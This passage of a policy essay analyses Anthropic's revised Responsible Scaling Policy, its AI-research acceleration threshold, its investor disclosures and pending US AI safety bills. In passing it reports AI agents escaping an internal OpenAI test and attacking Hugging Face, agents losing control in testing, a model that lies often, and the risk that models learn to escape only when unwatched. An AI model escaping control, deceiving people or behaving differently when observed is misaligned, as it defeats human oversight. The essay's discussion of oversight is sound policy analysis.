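Anthropic did not lower its existing protections, such as its filters against biological and chemical weapons. It also still promises to delay if it has a clear lead over every competitor in building a model that could dramatically speed up research, or if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. But it would need strong evidence about its rivals in both cases, and it concedes in the policy that it will often lack this information.

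Anthropic also calls the RSP voluntary, and has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties under laws such as California's SB 53. That law requires a company to follow its published framework. If Anthropic misses a goal on its roadmap, California can therefore probably penalise it only if the compliance framework contains the same promise, or if Anthropic misled the public about the goal.

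A company with two documents has a reason to put the legal minimum in the enforceable one and its ambitions in the other. This has a benefit, because a company with only one document might delete its ambitions. Coglianese and Lazer warned that firms plan less honestly when a regulator can hold them to everything they write. But a reader who sees a detailed safety policy and knows that the law requires companies to follow their frameworks could easily assume that the law covers the whole policy.

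### If rivals are less careful

The old promise to pause was weaker than it looked. The first version of the RSP, from 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was heading for imminent global catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund, the second version greatly broadened this exception. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection.

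Other companies have similar clauses. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind was more open-ended in its February 2025 framework. It presented some safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry, and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. Anthropic took this approach in 2026, a year after Google DeepMind, and drew much more controversy.

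Meta's 2025 framework had a similar effect because it defined a threshold by whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe. If a competitor's model already provided the same help, Meta's model would not meet that threshold.

Each clause is defensible, since a safeguard on one model achieves little if an attacker can use another. But the company itself decides whether its rivals are careless enough, and its decision can give the next company an excuse to do the same. Under version 3.0, Anthropic will also make a serious effort to match a significantly better safeguard that a competitor introduces, if it can do so at a similar cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model in the meantime.

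### The arguments over the rewrite

Anthropic defends version 3.0 partly by arguing that it is much harder than it had expected to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but these tests are not enough to show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a longer trial in which people did real laboratory work, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

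This uncertainty explains why crossing a threshold did little to persuade other companies or governments to act, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic had to give up the pause. That part of the argument depends mostly on cost. In May 2025 Anthropic faced the same uncertainty and switched on the safeguards as a precaution, at reasonable cost. The next set of safeguards would have been far more expensive. Anthropic quotes a RAND report on protecting model weights, which describes the highest security standard as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Under the old policy, an uncertain test result could therefore have stopped Anthropic's work for a long time.

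Anthropic replies that the public would also be worse off if it paused while others carried on, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. This is plausible but hard to test, and almost any company near the front could say the same. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation "has not yet arisen".

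Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, makes a different argument, about honesty. He says that if crossing a threshold triggers a pause or ruinously expensive safeguards, the people who interpret the tests have a reason to conclude that the model falls just short.

Something like this may have been happening. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic ruled that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do all the work of a junior researcher. It admitted that this was becoming hard to say with confidence and required more subjective judgement than it liked. The ruling rested mainly on a survey of 16 members of staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but found that the company had not adequately supported the conclusion. (To its credit, Anthropic had already promised to write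 a report on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models whether or not they crossed the line, and it published one that day.)

Critics of the rewrite think a promise was never a commitment if the company could withdraw it when it became restrictive. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe its promise to pause was firm. Mowshowitz now expects any leading developer to change a threshold if its model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He thinks companies should honour a threshold even when they believe it shouldn't count, because "that is what commitments are for", though he accepts that they sometimes need to relax their rules.

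Calling the old policy "never a commitment" goes too far. If Anthropic's account is right, the policy led the company to introduce its filters against biological weapons sooner, which means staff expected it to keep its word. But Anthropic could keep that promise without losing its position in the industry. Nobody has seen it keep a promise that would have meant losing that position, and Williams and Freund doubted that it would ever have paused.

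They were hostile to version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favourably, since they would rather a company be honest about its limits than maintain a promise it won't keep. They also say the change weakened a deterrent. Releasing a model in breach of a public promise would have drawn heavy criticism and perhaps a response from regulators. A company is unlikely to provoke the same reaction if it publishes a risk report admitting that the danger is too high and then explains why it will go ahead.

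### One threshold through 2026

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is a test of these arguments. If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic should have found it easier to admit crossing the threshold once crossing it no longer meant a pause. If the critics are right, Anthropic should have moved the threshold as it got close, or crossing it should have made little difference.

In version 3.0, Anthropic would cross this threshold with a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the overall rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic chose the overall rate of progress. The choice made a large difference, because making researchers more productive does not speed up other things progress depends on, such as the supply of computing power. *AI is dramatically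 accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) cites informal estimates by Anthropic staff that its internal models make them about 12 times as productive. If the threshold had referred to productivity, Anthropic would have been far past it. Still, "two years of progress in one" more naturally describes progress than productivity, so this looks like a genuine clarification.

The July revision is harder to classify. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company crosses the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. The second condition requires several things:

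- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
- That rate is also twice the fastest it has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models.
- AI has plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, a combined improvement of 9 times. Two such years would bring an improvement of 9 × 9 = 81 times, so Anthropic would have to achieve about that much in one year.

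The new wording excludes an important case, in which AI tools keep progress from slowing but don't speed it up. If progress would have fallen to half its usual rate without the tools, then AI has doubled the rate compared with what would have happened otherwise, but Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold. It explains that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, not steady progress. The reason is sensible, but the exclusion makes the threshold harder to cross, although counting progress that Anthropic merely expects makes it easier.

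The July wording took effect on July 8, a week before the date as of which the August risk report assessed Anthropic's models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that, in the public version of the report, Anthropic said its leading indicators showed that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". According to an outside commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company rated the risk from automated research as low, but was less confident than in February because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

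The private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also said it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from its figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

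METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed the early-warning line. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not crossed it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had more recently been improving at about twice their pace from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. With uncertainty that large, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless, and describing the speed-up as "less than a factor of 2" was misleadingly firm.

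Outsiders can't do the calculation themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason if AI research is speeding up, but removing the evidence also means the public has to trust Anthropic and METR on the threshold that may matter most.

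The August report counts against the stronger form of Karnofsky's argument. Anthropic no longer had to pause if it crossed the line, yet it still expressed more confidence in public than in private that it hadn't crossed it. It had other reasons to want to be below the line, including its reputation and its plans to sell shares to the public.

### What Anthropic told investors

The share sale seems to have produced the clearest statement. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed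 from current ones.

The admission gives Karnofsky some support, since a company facing an automatic pause might have spent months arguing that the evidence was unclear. But securities law could explain the admission just as well. A company that tells investors a risk is only possible after it has become a fact can face the kind of lawsuit that Facebook has been fighting for years, and Anthropic was offering shares worth roughly $60 billion at the price range in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). METR's findings had also just made it awkward to say nothing.

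Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic had not told investors which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. The day before the filing, it had said in a safety document for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". That is compatible with its statement in the filing, which concerned the direction of the company's research rather than a single model.

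Crossing the threshold changed little straight away. Anthropic told investors it was still "evaluating the implications". Its policy for this situation calls for ambitious security research, complete records of important AI development work, and AI systems that search those records for suspicious behaviour by staff or other AI systems. It also calls for deeper checks on whether models behave as intended, and better internal testing of Anthropic's filters. These measures are worthwhile, but Anthropic had already put most of them on its roadmap in February, to be done whether or not it crossed the threshold, so an if-then commitment to do them can't have much effect.

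Under the old policy, dramatic acceleration would have required Anthropic to have security good enough to stop state-backed thieves from stealing the model, or to pause. That rule might not have applied on 10 November, because the finding was about future models, but it would have applied soon if Anthropic's forecast was right. Anthropic had replaced its most demanding promise about this threshold less than nine months before announcing that it had met the threshold.

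Outside review is the most substantial part of what remains. Anthropic's policy requires it to send its risk reports at this stage to at least one independent expert, who may publish any criticism that contains no confidential information. Earlier reviews gave the company more control. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that Anthropic could have vetoed their October review or removed any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers expect different terms in future. But a reviewer who knows that the company can block publication may soften a criticism without being asked.

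### Slowing down without a rule

Companies can also do more than their frameworks require. In April, less than six weeks after publishing its new roadmap, Anthropic said it had achieved two of the roadmap's goals. It had launched its unconventional security research projects and completed an internal report on how changing the length of time it keeps data could improve its safeguards. This shows that companies can act on non-binding goals, but the work was probably well under way when Anthropic set these ones, and launching a research project is much easier than securing a model. Anthropic has replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for the projects themselves, which will be a better test.

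On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The RSP required neither step, though since April it has made explicit that Anthropic may pause in situations it doesn't list.

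In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was urging the whole industry to pause. But after reading Anthropic's October prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company would not slow down by itself. A month later it did, at least briefly, which few readers of its documents would have predicted.

The decision shows that a company can become more cautious after dropping a promise to be cautious, but its cause is less clear. The determination of 10 November may have played a part, in which case the threshold had an effect even without a pause attached. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents Anthropic's actions as showing that it believes in the principles he wants Congress to adopt, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. The delay may therefore have been partly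 an attempt to influence the law. It also came two weeks after California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, when any AI company had reason to look careful.

The delay was also short, and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, so the company can presumably make up much of the lost time later. But Anthropic said it wanted the time for safety work. If its staff use the six weeks to fix a serious security weakness, the delay will have been worthwhile even if it barely postpones the next model. Outsiders so far have no way to check what the staff have fixed.

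Under the old policy, training could not have resumed after a pause until the safeguards were good enough. Anthropic chose the length of this pause itself and can end it at any time. Amodei still considers a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. That is also an if-then commitment, but it has no threshold that outsiders could check.

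## What would make a required AI safety framework change conduct?

Anthropic can end its pause at any time, and neither California's law nor New York's would let an official extend it. Gallagher sees three gaps in the current laws: they set few minimum standards for a framework, provide no independent check that a company followed it, and do nothing to stop the company from weakening it. Governments have tried to fill similar gaps in other fields, but their experience is useful here only if AI companies respond to rules roughly as banks, factories and laboratories have.

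### How far the older evidence carries over

Only about five companies would face the heaviest duties in the original version of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), a commentary from the Canary Institute. Lori Bennear could compare about 31,000 factories, but an average across that many is a poor guide to what one chief executive will do. The big banks are the closest match here, since regulators criticised the plans of just 11 of them in 2014. That is too few for good statistics, but regulators could read each plan closely and send it back, which would be much harder with thousands of meat plants.

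AI companies also do much of their riskiest work in private. Companies describing their cybersecurity to investors are in a similar position, because they have reason to leave out details that attackers could use. Their descriptions turned out to be vague, and share prices didn't react to them. Secrecy doesn't always stop plans from working, since Massachusetts keeps its toxics plans confidential and factories under such laws still seem to have cut their pollution. But those factories also had to report their releases to a public inventory every year, and AI companies publish no comparable figure.

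Research funding is the closest match to AI development in speed of change. Some scientists told Neylon that a plan written with the grant application would have been useless because they did not yet know what data they would have. AI developers have a worse version of this problem, since they set thresholds for abilities that no model has shown yet.

Oil spills are the best comparison for harms too rare to count. BP's plan looked adequate for years because nothing tested it. AI may be somewhat easier to study because small failures are common. OpenAI, for example, told California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A regulator that collected reports of every such incident could see whether they were becoming rarer, although a company could also make them appear rarer by looking less hard for them.

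The argument for applying the older evidence to AI is mostly about incentives, which don't depend on the technology. AI developers, like food processors, write their own plans because they know more about their work than the government does. They also share corporate lawyers' incentive to write vaguely. SB 53 penalises a company that departs from its framework, so "may" is safer than "will". Follow-up is about as weak as it is for data management plans, where funders can terminate a grant but there is no public sign that they have.

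The older evidence is a better guide to how companies will write their frameworks than to how much good the frameworks will do, so Bennear's result is not a reliable forecast for AI. On the other hand, the leading AI developers wrote frameworks before any law required them, and some of their founders were worried about the technology from the start. A mandate may change little at those companies and more at the ones that wrote nothing until they had to.

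### What current rules leave out

Ethics boards can refuse a study before it begins, but the state laws give nobody that power over an AI model. The European Commission can restrict a model's sale, but it does not approve models in advance. A power to refuse would also have to cover more than public releases. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from an internal OpenAI test, so a power to block only launches would not have applied. A regulator that can't judge what it approves may also do harm, because its approval reassures everyone else, as happened with BP's spill plan.

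California's law and the EU's Code of Practice both set out what a framework must cover, but let the company decide how much risk is too much. Without choosing the safety techniques, lawmakers could require a threshold that outsiders can check, a safeguard tied to it, and a named person who can halt a release against the chief executive's wishes. Companies with weaker frameworks could often copy provisions from stronger ones. Precise thresholds encourage companies to game them, and xAI's model, which lies 49% of the time, may be an example, but that rate is still an improvement on 72%.

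Requirements for outside checks are inconsistent. The EU's Code usually requires them before a release, but California only requires a company to describe how it uses outside evaluators, not to hire any. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

No state law requires a company to list which of last year's promises it kept. Such a list would take little work, and NIH already asks researchers for something like it in their annual reports. Companies must report serious incidents, but SB 53's definition was too narrow to cover the Hugging Face attack. The July version of FRONTIER would have required companies to report any loss of control over a model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt.

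However, that version required very little detail in the reports and gave officials no power to demand documents. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* contrasts this with aviation. Pilots and others can report near misses confidentially, and usually avoid punishment if they do so promptly, while a separate agency with subpoena power investigates crashes. The US set up a board to investigate cyberattacks in 2022, but no statute protected it, and the government dissolved it in January 2025 during an investigation. The commentary also describes a danger specific to AI. A company that wants fewer escapes to report could train its models not to escape, but it might accidentally train them to escape only when nobody is watching, which would also reduce the number of reports.

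Employees are often the first to know when a company ignores its own framework. SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, and large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Other staff must rely on general employment law, which mainly protects people who report law-breaking. If someone had reported that Anthropic's filters were off for contractors, they might have been reporting only a breach of company policy.

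*Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026) says that the Act, a discussion draft from which FRONTIER grew, included whistleblower protections. The July bill created a confidential reporting channel that any member of the public could use, but it dropped those protections, so an employee could have lost her job for reporting an incident.

Finally, the laws barely restrict a company that wants to weaken its framework. SB 53 makes it publish and explain the change, but it can do so afterwards. A waiting period would do more. Anthropic dropped its requirement for security against sophisticated insiders eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. If the law had delayed any weakening by 90 days, Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard or delay the release. But companies make fewer promises if they can't easily withdraw them, so a waiting period needs minimum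 standards alongside it.

### What a violation costs

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company with $10 billion in quarterly revenue takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes.

Whether the fine deters a company also depends on what the company gains by breaking its promise. Suppose that following the framework would delay a new model by a week, and the delay would cost only 1% of that week's revenue, or about $7.6 million. The company would save money by breaking the framework even if it were certain to pay the fine. If the chance of having to pay were only one in four, the fine would need to be more than $30 million to deter it.

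Other penalties are larger. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of annual revenue, or about 11 days' revenue for a company of any size. The July version of FRONTIER allowed fines of $10 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. The same company earns about $109 million a day, so it could pay that fine every day and keep more than 90% of its revenue. The bill also made wilful violations a crime, which executives would probably take more seriously than the fines.

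Small fines can add up if a court counts many violations. California's suit against OpenAI seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. At that rate, 400 violations by one entity would match SB 53's $1 million maximum for a single violation. California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person a company misled, and OpenAI has many users. But no court has yet decided how to count violations in this case.

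A court order to stop can cost a company far more than a fine. If a judge blocked a product that brought in a tenth of the company's revenue, the company would lose about $76 million a week. The threat of such an order can be a strong incentive. Federal agencies pay no fine for a defective environmental impact statement, yet they spent years guarding against lawsuits because a judge could halt their projects. They also wrote much longer documents, and AI companies might do the same.

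Lawsuits can also bring out information, because companies must hand over internal records and executives must testify under oath. But this takes years, and OpenAI has so far answered California's subpoenas mostly with public or redacted material. Investors may get answers sooner. Anthropic told its investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research while its policy page still had no separate announcement. However, the duty to publish such information falls mainly on companies that sell shares to the public, and it covers safety only where safety matters to investors.

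Staff have some power because they are hard to replace. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. This is plausible, but he is describing his own company's good influence and gives no examples an outsider could check. It also works only for practices that candidates can see, such as publishing risk reports, and not for hidden ones, such as keeping filters running on a contractor platform.

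### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In October, Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, examine each developer periodically, and report any imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators if the payment was "not contingent on the evaluations' results".

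That condition would not have fixed the pollution audits in Gujarat, where a factory didn't need to pay for a particular reading because it could hire a more lenient auditor the next year.

The reform that worked in Gujarat could be adapted for AI. Developers would pay into a fund, a public body would assign and rotate the evaluators, and a second team would repeat some of the tests without warning. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise $40 million a year from a company with annual revenue of $40 billion. Independent evaluators might be harder to find than the money, because the companies want to hire the same experts who can test these models. To monitor this problem, the July version of FRONTIER required the GAO to report every year on whether the auditors were still independent.

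Critics of Anthropic's draft were more concerned about when the government could act. The draft would let it block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk, from certain causes, of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the bill.

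*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), a response to a similar proposal from OpenAI, objects that audits and tests for severe risks rely on methods that do not yet exist. That is a good reason not to expect an auditor to certify that a model is safe, but auditors can still check whether the company did what it promised. Checking whether a filter is switched on requires no new methods, and an auditor who had tested every platform where people could use Claude could have found Anthropic's gap long before 11 months had passed.

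Gallagher adds that an honest audit achieves little if the company set itself an undemanding standard. She expects Anthropic would pass an audit against its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy SB 53, because it designed the framework to be easy to pass.

### Who writes the standard

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, has defended leaving the details to developers. As Gallagher summarises his argument, AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should lead. On this view, SB 53's lack of prescription is arguably a strength.

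Anthropic's own experts chose biological tests that its models soon passed, and they had to keep rewriting the threshold for automated research. Legislators would probably have set worse tests and thresholds and taken longer to correct them. *Trust but Verify* calls the choice of when to regulate an "evidence dilemma" because governments that act early may lock in bad rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. It presents SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for better rules later.

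But Ball's argument is strongest for technical methods, such as how to test a model for dangerous knowledge of biology. Engineers have no special authority to decide how large a risk of mass death the public should accept. The speed of change also doesn't explain why companies should check their own compliance. In a September letter to the Senate, a coalition including ARI, Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked it to let the government set binding standards and to make independent audits compulsory (ARI, 2026).

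Gallagher suggests copying the way the US sets accounting rules. A private body of experts, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules for companies' accounts under SEC oversight. Listed companies fund the board through compulsory fees, so none of them can cut off its money in protest. The analogy is imperfect because accountants had centuries of practice to turn into rules, while AI evaluators have had a few years.

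Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed going further and creating a market in regulation. The government would set the outcomes, and private regulators that it licensed and supervised would compete to develop ways of achieving them. Each AI company would have to be overseen by one of them. These regulators could pay for scarce experts and update their tests faster than a legislature could. This would address Ball's concern about speed without letting companies write their own standards.

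Regulators might compete for customers by being lenient. Credit rating agencies had this incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate mortgage investments that later collapsed. An AI regulator would have only about five large customers to compete for, so it could lose a fifth of the market by offending one of them. Hadfield and Clark propose that the government withdraw the licence of any regulator that fails to achieve the required outcomes. That could work for common harms such as fraud. For unprecedented catastrophes, though, a lax regulator and an excellent one might have the same perfect record for years, so the government would have to judge them on smaller incidents and surprise tests.

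### Three bills in Congress

Three bills introduced or drafted in 2026 would give the Commerce Department a new AI regulator, a system for evaluating models and the power to block dangerous ones. None is law. The table compares the bills using Hashim and colleagues' descriptions from 4 December.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Rep. Maloy (Republican) |
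| Status | Revised version of a July bill | Introduced | Discussion draft |
| Who tests models? | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| What must a model satisfy? | No binding federal safety standards | Needs approval before release | Government safety standards |
| Do stronger state laws survive? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July with support from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A month later, one cosponsor was still pressing for a committee session in September and wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House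 floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

The July version would have replaced parts of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally joined it, but the two are still talking. Ball's argument supports this bill because it prescribes the least. The argument against it is that, without federal standards, the independent organisations may end up checking whether companies keep their own undemanding promises.

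The MONITOR Act would make approval a legal requirement. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise how the Trump administration already handles new models. A company would have to show officials that a model is safe enough before launch, instead of explaining itself afterwards. Ethics boards also require approval in advance, and nobody has shown how much harm they prevent. Officials would have to decide what is safe enough while the tests are still poor, and slow approval could delay models that help people find and fix security flaws. If approval applies only at release, it would not cover accidents during internal testing.

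The SAFE AI Act would cover internal use as well. Its sponsors published an outline for comment on 19 November and the draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs as saying that "no industry gets to police itself". Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before staff or customers used them. A developer would also be liable if its model took unintended actions that harmed outsiders. Liability avoids some of the trouble with small fines, since the company pays for the damage it causes, but no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

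Permanent evaluators could end up like the US meat inspectors, who could check whether staff followed a safety plan but generally couldn't judge whether the plan was any good. To hire people who can do both, the government would have to outbid AI companies. It could instead borrow them from those companies, but they might then expect to return to their old employers.

The draft would also let officials limit how fast a company's models improve, or the resources used to develop them. Limits on the pace of improvement would be hard to enforce with current measurements. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.3 to 3 times their earlier pace, so a legal limit of twice the earlier pace would lie well inside the margin of error. Officials could measure computing power much more easily, but a limit on it would not stop a company from making its algorithms more efficient.

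The present Congress ends in early January, and any of the three bills it hasn't passed by then will have to start again in the next one. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months, so even if it were signed in January, it would not fully apply until the middle of 2028. Anthropic took less than half of those 18 months to go from replacing its most demanding promise about automated research to announcing that it had met the threshold.
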